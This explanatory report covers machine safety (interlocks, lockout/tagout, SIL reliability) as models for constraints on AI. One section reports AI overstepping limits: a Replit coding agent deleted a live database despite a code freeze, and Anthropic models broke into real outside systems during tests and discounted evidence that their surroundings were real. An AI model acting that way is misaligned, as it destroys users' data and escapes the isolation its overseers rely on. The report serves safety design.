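# Industrial lockout/tagout, interlocks and safety integrity levels as models for constraints on AI

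## Background: interlocked guards and the basic terms of machine safety

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that protects people from equipment that can crush, cut, burn or electrocute them. The US workplace regulation 29 CFR 1910.147 requires workers to cut off a machine's energy and lock it off before they service the machine. The international standard ISO 14119 covers interlocks, which stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Another international standard, IEC 61508, specifies how reliably an electronic safety system must work and how rigorously its makers must develop it. People concerned with AI look to these three because each places the constraint outside the thing it constrains. A padlock on the power switch, for example, holds regardless of what the machine's controls are doing. Some of these people have proposed AI safeguards that would likewise be separate from the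 systems they constrain.

### A press with an interlocked guard

In a press that shapes sheet metal, an electric motor drives a heavy ram down onto a die, and between strokes an operator reaches in to change the part. The ram is the hazard. The press is in a safe state, meaning the hazard cannot cause harm, when the ram is at rest and no power reaches the motor. A hinged guard covers the opening, but someone could still run the press with the guard open, so the designer adds an interlock. The current ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions from operating under specified conditions, generally as long as a guard is not closed.

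Suppose the operator opens the guard while the ram is moving.

1. The guard swings away from the frame and takes the actuator with it. The actuator is a part such as a cam, a shaped metal tongue or a magnet, and it transmits the guard's position.
2. A position switch on the frame responds to the actuator's movement and opens an electrical contact.
3. A logic unit, often a safety relay or a small safety controller, loses the switch's signal and issues a stop command.
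4. The logic unit cuts the current to the coil of the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor. Without that current the contactor "drops out": springs push its contacts apart.
5. The motor loses power, a brake halts the ram, and the press is in its safe state.

The whole sequence is a safety function, meaning an action that brings a system to a safe state or keeps it there when a specified dangerous condition arises.

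Each electrical step works by the loss of current, so a broken wire stops the press just as an open guard does. Other faults can keep current flowing while the guard is open, as when a switch's contacts weld together. *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119* (Görnemann, 2016), a guide from the sensor maker SICK, explains the usual countermeasure. Rigid parts link the guard to the switch contacts, so that opening the guard forces the contacts apart even if they have welded.

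A welded contact is a random failure, one in which hardware wears out or breaks at a time nobody can predict, though engineers can estimate the rate. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, software or procedure. If the designer's drawing connects the switch to the wrong input, every press of that model has the fault from the start, and so does a second logic unit wired from the same drawing. Duplicate hardware helps only against random failures, and only if no single cause disables both copies. If metal dust jams two identical switches on one door, that is a common-cause failure. To protect against this, Görnemann describes switches that the guard actuates in different ways, and pairs of channels that use different kinds of energy, with one acting directly on the hydraulic power and the other operating a valve electronically. Two safeguards are more independent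 when they share fewer parts, programs and supplies, because fewer faults can then affect both.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. If nobody opens a guard for a year, a broken switch on it goes undetected for that year. When a safety function must meet one of the stricter safety integrity levels (the reliability grades defined in IEC 61508 and related standards), and only a manual test would reveal accumulating faults, ISO 14119 calls for that test monthly or yearly, depending on the level.

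### Stopping time and guard locking

A heavy ram takes time to stop, and a hand takes time to reach it. The interlock protects the operator only if the ram stops first. A companion standard, ISO 13855, turns this race into a distance. The trade publication Drives and Controls gives the 2024 formula as

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

where S is the minimum distance between safeguard and hazard in millimeters, K is the speed of approach, and T is the overall response time of the system in seconds. DDS and Z are allowances, for instance for how far a person can reach past the safeguard. K is 2,000 mm per second for a moving arm. If that gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 mm per second, a walking speed, but may not go below 500 mm. Whoever measures T on a new machine takes the highest of ten readings.

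Ignoring the allowances, a press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs its guard at least 400 mm from the ram. A press that takes 1.5 seconds needs 2,400 mm, calculated at walking speed, which is too far away for any operator to load parts. The formula also doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, which ISO excludes from the standard's scope.

A press that stops slowly needs guard locking, which holds the guard shut until the moving parts have stopped. ISO defines guard locking by three conditions: the hazardous functions cannot operate until the guard is closed and locked; the guard stays locked until the risk has ceased; and closing and locking the guard allows the machine to run but does not by itself start it. A timer or a sensor that detects standstill can release the lock. If designers choose a timer, its failure must not shorten the delay. Locks that protect people should normally need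 energy to open, so that the guard stays shut if the power fails while the ram is still coasting. On a large machine the lock could trap someone inside, so the standard also provides for escape and emergency releases.

### Types of interlocking device

ISO 14119 sorts interlocking devices by how the switch senses the guard and whether the actuator is coded. The third edition, published in September 2024, added trapped-key devices as a fifth type.

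| Type | How it works | Actuator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact | Uncoded | Hinged interlocking device |
| 2 | Mechanical contact | Coded | Tongue-actuated position switch |
| 3 | No contact | Uncoded | Proximity switch |
| 4 | No contact | Coded | Switch that responds to an RFID tag |
| 5 | Traps or releases a key | Not applicable | Door lock, key-operated switch, key exchange unit |

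A coded actuator has a shape or signal that fits a particular switch. The coding level is low with 1 to 9 available variations, medium with 10 to 1,000, and high with more than 1,000. The level matters because a worker can use any magnet to fool an uncoded magnetic switch, but a highly coded RFID switch responds only to its own tag or a copy of it.

Type 5 devices work by passing a key from one lock to another. In a simple arrangement, the operator can take the key out of the power switch only by turning the power off. The same key opens the guard and stays locked in place while the guard is open, so the operator cannot use it to turn the power back on. Some systems also release a "personnel key", which the person entering keeps to prevent an unexpected start.

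### Why workers defeat interlocks

Defeat means making a protective device inoperative or bypassing it, so that the machine runs without the protection its designer intended. The definition in ISO 14119 covers defeat that is reasonably foreseeable, by hand or with readily available objects. ISO's examples include screws, needles, coins, adhesive tape, string, wire, screwdrivers and pliers, along with spare actuators and uncontrolled spare keys. Designers can make defeat harder by mounting the switch out of reach or out of sight, fixing it with fasteners that do not come undone, or adding a second device and having the controls check that the two agree.

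It is hard to know how often workers bypass protective devices, since accident statistics do not record it. The fullest evidence comes from the German metalworking industry. In 2006 the HVBG, a federation of accident insurers and forerunner of today's DGUV (German Social Accident Insurance), published a study in two parts. For the first, 940 people completed a short questionnaire; about 65% of them were inspectors or workplace safety specialists. On average they estimated that workers had manipulated almost 37% of the protective devices on machines. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an account by three of the researchers, breaks this down into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The figure is an average of opinions, not a count of devices. Safety specialists inside the companies gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

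For the second part, inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a manipulated device on a factory visit or when staff pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. These probably over-represent defeats that an inspector can see, but they document specific faults on real machines, which makes the estimate easier to believe. Workers had plugged a detached actuator into a Type 2 switch, bridged the switch electrically or removed it. Defeating the device took about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three quarters of the cases needed no special effort such as making or buying a tool. 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment does not explain the defeats. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means of defeat with the machine.

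Workers defeated the devices mostly for practical reasons. In the short questionnaire, 43% of the answers concerned time (faster work, pressure to perform, higher output). Operators in the 202 cases also wanted to see what the tool was doing, which the guard often prevented. DGUV reports that about 30 to 40% of the machines on which workers had defeated a device for automatic running or for setting up offered no safe way to do the job without defeating it. In 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a device for one task did not restore it for automatic running. Operators also thought the danger small, rating it 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it 4.23. Companies tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the cases.

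This is why ISO 14119 has a clause on design "to minimize the motivation to defeat" as well as measures against defeat itself. A setter who can't watch the tool with the guard shut has a reason to get around any switch, and a better switch mostly adds to the 12 minutes. A setting mode that lets the tool creep forward with the guard open, under the setter's direct control, removes that reason. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most manipulation to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept, which fits the survey. As Görnemann describes the 2013 edition's procedure, the designer applies the basic measures, uses a method from DGUV's research institute to assess how strong the motive for defeat remains, and adds further measures where it is strong. One requirement directly reduces the motive to force an electromagnetic guard lock, which a strong enough pull can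 open without breaking. The machine must then be prevented from restarting for a while, for example ten minutes, a delay meant to take as long as repairing a broken lock.

A later DGUV survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, suggests that the problem has persisted. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently. This does not show a fall from the earlier study's 37%, because that study counted devices in metalworking, while this one counted machines across many industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the figure was 39.6%. Respondents most often said that safeguards were defeated for troubleshooting. Where managers tolerated defeat, the share of machines affected was 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was twice as high. This is a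 correlation among volunteers who answered a five-minute questionnaire, but it is consistent with the 2006 cases.

### The Therac-25

Workers remove the interlocks from some machines, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, without them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

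The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the usual current at a target, and a metal filter weakened and evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, it reached the patient at full strength. Machines of this kind traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent that, and the predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks plus separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, software checks replaced many interlocks in the new design, and the same computer positioned the turntable and checked its position.

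On March 21, 1986, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already read the first entry, so the beam was set for X-rays while the turntable was positioned for electrons. The software apparently did not check that the two matched, and the screen showed "beam ready". The machine stopped after the first burst and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. Such stops were common, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same center received an overdose in the same way on April 11 and died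 within three weeks.

The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on the center's Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. Students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After the Texas accidents, Borger found that certain editing sequences caused the trips, and he traced them to the error that had killed the patients in Tyler. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

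The same software error was present in the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, but it killed people only in the Therac-25, which had no separate hardware to stop it. The Therac-20's protective circuits monitored the beam itself and used none of the program's data, so they did not have to anticipate this or any other particular bug. An extra check inside the Therac-25's software might have caught the mismatch, but it would have run on the same computer and read the same variables. This comparison concerns only the Tyler error, and Leveson and Turner stress that fixing the software flaws one by one did not make the machine safe. The Therac-20's hardware also concealed the bug. Fuses had been blowing at the Chicago center for as long as it had owned the machine, and AECL meanwhile reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the same protection.

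AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It also gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. In effect, the analysis counted random failures and ignored systematic ones. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review thirty years later, traces this thinking to electromechanical machines, which engineers could test almost exhaustively before use. That left mainly wear-out failures, so a reliable machine was usually a safe one. Engineers cannot test software this thoroughly, yet Leveson finds that it still often replaces hardware interlocks.

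According to the *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, engineers who re-examined the code after the accidents found no improper execution path in the functions that control beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was so complex, and the time so short, that they had little confidence in the result. AECL retrofitted those functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

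## Lockout/tagout: isolating energy and proving that it is isolated

An interlock protects people who are using a machine. A mechanic who climbs into a press to replace its brake needs protection for hours, including from a colleague who might close the guard and start the press without knowing that anyone is inside. In lockout, the mechanic disconnects the press from its energy sources, padlocks the disconnecting device in the off position and keeps the key. In tagout, the mechanic hangs a warning tag on the device instead of a padlock.

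The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued 29 CFR 1910.147 on September 1, 1989, as *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). OSHA relied heavily on a 1982 standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), according to its later request for information about possible changes to the rule, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019). The rule covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy and hurt someone. It does not cover construction, agriculture, or oil and gas drilling, among other industries.

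### The six steps

The text of the rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets out six steps in a fixed order. For the mechanic at the press, they might go like this:

1. Preparation. Before anyone turns the press off, the mechanic must know what kinds of energy it uses, how much of each, what harm they can do and how to control them. Here they are the motor's electricity, compressed air and the weight of the raised ram.
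2. Shutdown. The mechanic or the operator stops the press by its normal procedure, because an abrupt stop can create hazards of its own.
3. Isolation. The mechanic operates every energy-isolating device the job requires. An energy-isolating device physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, as a disconnect switch does for the motor and a line valve for the air.
4. Lock or tag. The mechanic attaches a lock or tag to each of these devices. A lock must hold the device in the safe or off position, and it must show who put it there.
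5. Stored energy. Air remains in the pipes after the valve closes, and the ram can still fall. The mechanic bleeds off the air and props up the ram with a block. If energy could build up again, checks must continue until the work is finished or the danger has passed.
6. Verification. Before starting work, the mechanic confirms that the press is isolated and has no energy left, for instance by pressing the start button.

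Verification catches mistakes in the earlier steps. If a mechanic has locked the disconnect switch of the neighboring press by mistake, pressing start on the press being serviced exposes the error before anyone reaches in. But pressing start would not show that the ram is about to fall, so verification depends on the first step having identified every energy source.

Employers must write down these procedures for their machines, except for simple equipment with a single energy source, no stored energy and no history of such accidents. They must also train their workers. At least once a year, an authorized employee who does not use the procedure must inspect how others carry it out.

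### Removing the lock

Before the press runs again, the mechanic checks that the parts are intact, no tools are left inside and everyone is clear. The worker who applied a lock normally removes it, which gives the person at risk control over the restart. A production manager who wants to restart the press quickly has to find that worker first.

A worker sometimes goes home with the key, so as an exception the employer may have the lock removed under a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by its owner. At a minimum, the employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure that they know the lock is gone before they resume work there.

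In group lockout, each worker needs protection equivalent to a personal lock. A crew can lock the isolating devices and put the keys in a box, to which each member adds a personal padlock. Nobody can reach the keys until every worker has removed their padlock. One authorized employee has primary responsibility for the group and must be able to find out who is still exposed. When shifts change, the incoming workers must take over the protection without a gap.

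Full lockout is impractical for some small, frequent jobs. The rule doesn't cover normal production, and it covers servicing during production only if a worker must remove or bypass a safety device, or place part of the body where the machine could injure it. Even then, the rule exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and similar work if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and other measures protect the worker effectively. Without such an exception, workers would have to interrupt their work many times a day, and the German surveys of defeated interlocks show that people bypass safeguards that interfere with frequent tasks.

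### Why a lock counts for more than a tag

A lock is a physical restraint, and OSHA requires it to be strong enough that removing it takes excessive force or unusual techniques, such as bolt cutters. A tag carries a message such as "Do Not Start", and its fastening must withstand a pull of only 50 pounds, about the strength of a nylon cable tie. This keeps the tag from falling off but doesn't stop anyone from throwing the switch. Workers who rely on tags must learn that they are "essentially warning devices" and "may evoke a false sense of security".

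OSHA accepts tags without locks in two situations. In the first, the isolating device cannot take a lock. Such devices should become rarer, because since January 2, 1990, employers have had to make sure that isolating devices can accept a lock whenever they install a machine or carry out a major repair or modification. In the second, the device can take a lock, but the employer demonstrates that its tagout program is as safe as lockout. To do this, the employer must follow all the rules for tags and add whatever else is needed to match the safety of lockout. The rule's examples are physical: removing part of the isolating circuit, blocking a control switch, opening a second disconnect or taking the handle off a valve.

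### How often employers break the rule

Lockout/tagout ranked third on OSHA's preliminary list of the most frequently cited standards for fiscal 2026, with 1,863 violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Beyond the Rankings* (2026). The rule was then 37 years old, and its central instruction is short. Prent Cline, an OSHA enforcement official, said that many of the employers inspected are small or midsize and that some do not fully understand the requirements. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Lockout/Tagout Violations Persist Despite Clear OSHA Standards* (2026) instead cites production pressure and complex systems, which can undermine lockout even at workplaces that comply.

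The count does not give a rate of violation, because OSHA does not inspect every workplace and the list does not include machines that workers locked out properly. It is also a poor guide to trends. IMPO's *Fall Protection Leads OSHA's Top 10 Safety Violations for 15th Straight Year* gives a preliminary figure of 2,177 for fiscal 2025, an apparent fall of 14%. Preliminary citations also fell by about 32% for fall protection and 23% for hazard communication, which looks more like a change in inspections or in the period counted than a sudden improvement in three unrelated practices. The preliminary 2025 list covered October 1 to August 12, according to Safety+Health's *Fall Protection No. 1 on OSHA's 'Top 10' list* (2025), and Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025* gives a final count of 2,562 for that year.

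A lockout/tagout violation doesn't always mean that someone reached into a live machine. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) attributes more than 70% of violations to missing paperwork rather than missing locks. A missing procedure can still be dangerous if it would have been the only record of a machine's second power supply, but we can't tell from the citation alone whether anyone was exposed.

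### Control-circuit devices and the Nucor variance

A push button or selector switch is a control-circuit device, which signals a machine to stop without physically cutting its energy. OSHA excludes such devices from its definition of an energy-isolating device. The stop button on the press opens the contactor that feeds the motor, but the supply side of the contactor stays live. A welded contact, a short circuit or a software error could keep the motor energized or start it again. An interlock on the guard has the same limitation, so opening the guard does not count as lockout, however good the switch is.

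Nucor Steel Connecticut, which makes steel rod and coiled rebar, wanted permission to rely on such a circuit. At its Wallingford mill, hot steel passes through grooves in a series of heavy rolls. Cooling water rusts the grooves not in use, and workers remove the rust with a hand grinder. Since 2012 they had done this with the rolls stopped and locked out. But the disconnect switches were in a motor control room where an arc flash (an electrical explosion) could injure workers, and Nucor allowed only qualified electricians inside. So the workers doing the grinding could not apply their own locks to the switches or check that someone else had.

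Nucor applied in September 2014 for a variance, an official permission to protect workers by other means. OSHA granted it in April 2016, in *Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Grant of a Permanent Variance* (2016). The system combined a trapped key with two lock boxes and with safety relays that monitored the circuit. Before grinding began, the crew had to do the following:

1. The operator in the control station, called the pulpit, pressed the emergency stop, turned the key to off and removed it. A green "safe to work" lamp had to light up and a red lamp had to go out.
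2. The operator put the key in a box in the pulpit and closed it with two locks, a personal one and one reserved for this equipment.
3. The leader of the crew took the key to the equipment lock down to a second box on the mill floor.
4. The leader and every worker put personal locks on the second box and kept their own keys.
5. The leader pressed the start button to check that the rolls stayed still and looked for other sources of energy. The workers also confirmed that the equipment was dead.

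To restart the mill, the crew followed the steps in reverse. The equipment key stayed in the second box until every worker had removed their personal lock, and the operator needed that key to open the first box and get the trapped key.

This reproduced the padlocks of group lockout, but the chain ended in a relay, which OSHA still classed as control circuitry. The agency therefore assessed the whole system against full lockout. According to its 2019 request for information, workers kept personal control over the restart through the key and the group lock box, they could verify for themselves that the rolls had no power, and the locks made it easy to identify, before a restart, everyone who was exposed. Ordinary lockout had given the grinders neither personal control nor a way to verify, because the disconnects were in a room they could not enter.

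OSHA also concluded that a fault in the circuit, such as a welded relay contact, would not cause a critical failure without alerting the workers, that the system would revert to a safe mode, and that it resisted bypass as well as full lockout did. Nucor's relay had to be "control reliable", meaning that no single fault results in the loss of the safety function. This requirement protects well against random failures but less well against a design error shared by all the relays. Nucor supplied a certificate for the trapped-key interlock from the testing laboratory TÜV Rheinland and reviews of the circuit by independent experts.

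The permission covered only one task at one plant, and if anyone did other maintenance on the rolls at the same time, everybody had to use full lockout. Nucor had to check the system visually every day, test it every quarter, report any recordable injury from the procedure within eight hours and send OSHA an evaluation every year. OSHA revoked the permission in August 2023 because Nucor no longer did the work and had asked for the revocation (*Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Revocation of Permanent Variance*, 2023). The notice mentions no accident, but a few years without one, on one task at one mill, would be weak evidence of safety.

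By then a second company, the car-parts maker Gestamp, had made a similar case. It used a laser to trim metal inside a closed cell, and workers swept out the debris at the end of each shift. The sweeping took about 15 minutes, but after a full shutdown the laser needed from 30 minutes to several hours to power up again. Gestamp also argued that switching its main disconnects frequently would raise the risk of arc flash because they were not built for it. OSHA's *Gestamp West Virginia* (2021) allowed workers to leave the main power on, open the cell's interlocked door, and put personal padlocks on a slide bar that kept the door from closing. The open door stopped the laser and the moving parts, and the padlocks held the interlock in that safe position. Before entering, workers pressed the activation button to check that the turntable stayed still.

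### OSHA's planned revision

After the Nucor case, OSHA saw a possible basis for allowing control-circuit devices more generally. In its 2019 request for information, it asked under what conditions they could be safe. It was considering them for jobs, such as setting up a machine, that are too large for the minor-servicing exception but do not involve taking much of the machine apart or entering places that are hard to escape quickly. It also asked whether robots that move around or work beside people called for other changes. The 2016 edition of the ANSI standard on which the original rule was based already let employers use alternatives to lockout once they had assessed the risks and shown that the alternative was effective, though lockout remained the primary method.

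Before a circuit can replace a disconnect switch, someone has to decide how reliable it must be. OSHA pointed to standards that grade reliability. Those of the International Electrotechnical Commission use safety integrity levels, and ISO 13849-1 assigns "performance levels" to safety functions. Both consider the whole system, its components, the operating environment and the effects of failure. Under the 1989 rule, a mechanic can look at a padlocked switch, but judging a safety circuit would take calculations and test records. Small employers who struggle with the existing rule would probably have to trust a supplier for those.

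Seven years later, the revision was still only planned. The federal agenda of July 3, 2026 scheduled a proposed rule for November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. In the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA labels the change deregulatory. It argues that the existing rule impedes innovation and that newer controls may improve safety, but lists the risks, costs and benefits as still "under development". By early December there were no news reports that OSHA had published the proposal, so control-circuit devices still did not count as isolation.

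### Two AI incidents compared with lockout/tagout

No researcher or AI laboratory appears to have proposed lockout/tagout itself for AI, so the comparison that follows is this report's own analogy. Two incidents fit the steps closely enough to make it useful.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. The freeze therefore worked like a tag on a switch that anyone could throw. By OSHA's logic, a tag alone would not have been acceptable, because an administrator can lock this kind of switch by withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company had begun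 to separate development databases from live ones automatically, a step toward isolating live data instead of relying on warnings.

Withdrawing permission is still weaker than opening a disconnect switch, because it relies on software, which can have bugs. Passwords the agent has already copied and jobs it has already scheduled are the equivalent of stored energy, since they may keep working after an administrator cuts off its main access. Someone would have to find and cancel these, then verify the result by attempting a harmless change from the agent's own account.

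The other case involves four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In lockout terms, work began without the sixth step, verifying isolation. The testers could have done the equivalent of pressing the start button by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each run and after any configuration change. One failed attempt would not prove that every route was closed, just as a dead start button doesn't prove that the ram can't fall, so the testers would also need a complete list of connections.

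Verification would have addressed only part of the problem. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Lockout mainly guards against human ignorance and haste, and it doesn't have to stop a press from finding another power source after a mechanic locks the first one. An AI agent with a task to finish may try other routes, including ones that nobody listed.

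The larger limit is that lockout protects a worker by making the machine unusable during repair. This suits an AI system that its operators have taken out of service, or a single connection that a test does not need. But most constraints on AI have to hold while the system is doing useful work, with access to at least some of the things it could damage.

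## Safety integrity levels: how reliable a safety function must be

A chemical reactor needs protection while it is running, when its operators can't lock it off. They rely on a safety instrumented system: sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as valves, which carry out safety functions separately from normal process control. If the pressure climbs too high, a sensor detects it, the logic unit sends a signal and a valve shuts off the feed. Nobody can tell by looking whether this chain will work in an emergency that may be years away. IEC 61508 therefore assigns safety functions to four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

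### From a hazard to a reliability target

In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and this function must meet SIL 2. The distance and the time come from a hazard analysis, which establishes what the function has to do. The required SIL is based on a risk assessment of how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often people lift the cover. The guide gives designs that remove the hazard altogether priority over safety functions.

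For a function that acts rarely, the target follows from a short formula:

required PFD = tolerable accident frequency / frequency of demands

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function fails on a demand, an occasion when it has to act. Suppose the reactor's pressure runs out of control once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The safety function can then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The standard provides the method, but the company, its regulator or the standards of its industry set the tolerable frequency.

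How often demands occur depends largely on the ordinary control system, so companies could make their task easier by assuming that this system rarely fails. The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, therefore does not accept claims of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about one every 11 years, for a control system not built as a safety system.

The formula also assumes that whatever causes the demand does not disable the safety function. If the controller and the safety system share a pressure sensor that sticks at a low reading, the controller lets the pressure rise and the safety system does not act. Engineers must add such common-cause failures to the calculation wherever the two systems are not independent enough, according to the IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*

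The standard uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that face no more than one demand a year. For a guard that workers open many times a day, or for a function that runs continuously, such as fly-by-wire flight control, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
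| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is about the number of hours in a year. The reactor's target of 5 × 10⁻⁴ falls in SIL 3.

### What a SIL covers

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve, including anything a human operator has to do. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, or one in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care. A function that depends on an operator's response can therefore hardly exceed SIL 1, however reliable its electronics are.

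Manufacturers nevertheless advertise individual parts by SIL. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump" because a pump is safe or unsafe only in a particular application. HSE considers certificates for parts useful but still expects plant operators to confirm the SIL of the whole function. Independent bodies issue the certificates, since IEC does not issue any.

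To earn a SIL, a safety function must meet two conditions besides a low calculated PFD, according to ABB, which supplies industrial safety systems. The first concerns the architecture, including hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults the hardware can suffer and still do its job. The second is systematic capability, which reflects how well the developers have guarded against mistakes in specification, design and software. The standard calls for stricter development methods at higher SILs. People who did not do the work must then assess it, and at SIL 4 they must come from a separate organization.

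Under the standard, these duties continue through the installation, operation, maintenance, modification and dismantling of a safety function. If one system carries out several safety functions with different SILs, the whole system must meet the requirements for the highest, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. This gives designers a reason to keep safety functions few, simple and separate from everything else.

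### What a second channel adds

Suppose the company first builds the reactor's safety function as a single channel, with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. Together they have 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that nobody notices, or about one in 114 years. Once a year, technicians carry out a proof test, which exercises the function and reveals hidden faults. Right after the test, the chance that the channel is dead is close to zero, and it climbs steadily until the next one. With λ as the failure rate and T as the hours between tests, the average is half the final value:

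PFD ≈ λT / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is in the SIL 2 range and almost nine times the target. If the company tested only once in ten years, the PFD would rise to about 4.4 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 range. *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (The 61508 Association, 2012) covers the full formulas in Part 6 of the standard, which also allow for the time a channel is out of service and for faults the proof test misses.

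The company now adds a second channel, either of which can shut off the feed. If the two failed independently, the PFD would be (λT)² / 3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, good enough for SIL 4. But some failures disable both channels. If β is the fraction of failures that they share, then

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

where the first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide and the second covers shared ones.

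| Design | PFD | SIL range | Meets the target of 5 × 10⁻⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 | No |
| Two channels, none shared | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | Yes |
| Two channels, 10% shared | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | Yes, narrowly |
| Two channels, 50% shared | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2 | No |

If 10% of failures are shared, they account for about 95% of the remaining risk, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely reduce it. If 50% are shared, the second channel only halves the risk, which the company could have achieved by testing the original channel every six months.

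Separating the channels is a better use of money. HSE suggests physical distance, separate power and air supplies, and equipment that differs in technology, manufacturer or software. Maintenance matters too, because a technician who calibrates both sensors with the same faulty gauge disables both.

β is the weak point of the calculation because shared failures are rare and a plant may never have one. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating the effect of hardware-related common-cause failures, but it doesn't cover a bug in a program that both channels run. IEC has put requirements on common-cause failures into Part 2 of the standard's third edition, which is close to publication.

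### How much testing can prove

Engineers can also try to measure a PFD directly by subjecting the function to many demands and counting failures. If the true PFD is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So to show with 95% confidence that a PFD is below 10⁻³, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a failure. If the function fails once, they need about 4,700 demands in total.

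This is feasible for a valve on a test bench, but the demands must be independent and represent the function's operating conditions. Running the same emergency 3,000 times through a deterministic program gives little more information than running it once.

By the same reasoning, a system in continuous operation would have to run for 3 × 10⁷ hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure to support a claim that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. Ten thousand identical units could accumulate those hours in four months if they all worked in similar conditions and every dangerous failure was reported. Strictly speaking, the count would start again whenever the manufacturer changed the software.

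### The dispute over software

Redmill accepts that engineers can calculate a believable failure rate for hardware made of simple components with a known history. They cannot calculate one for software, because its faults are all systematic, and testing takes too long to establish one. The standard therefore uses the SIL to choose how rigorous the development process must be. Redmill objects that following the process for SIL 3 does not show that the product fails as rarely as SIL 3 requires, and that people routinely assume it does.

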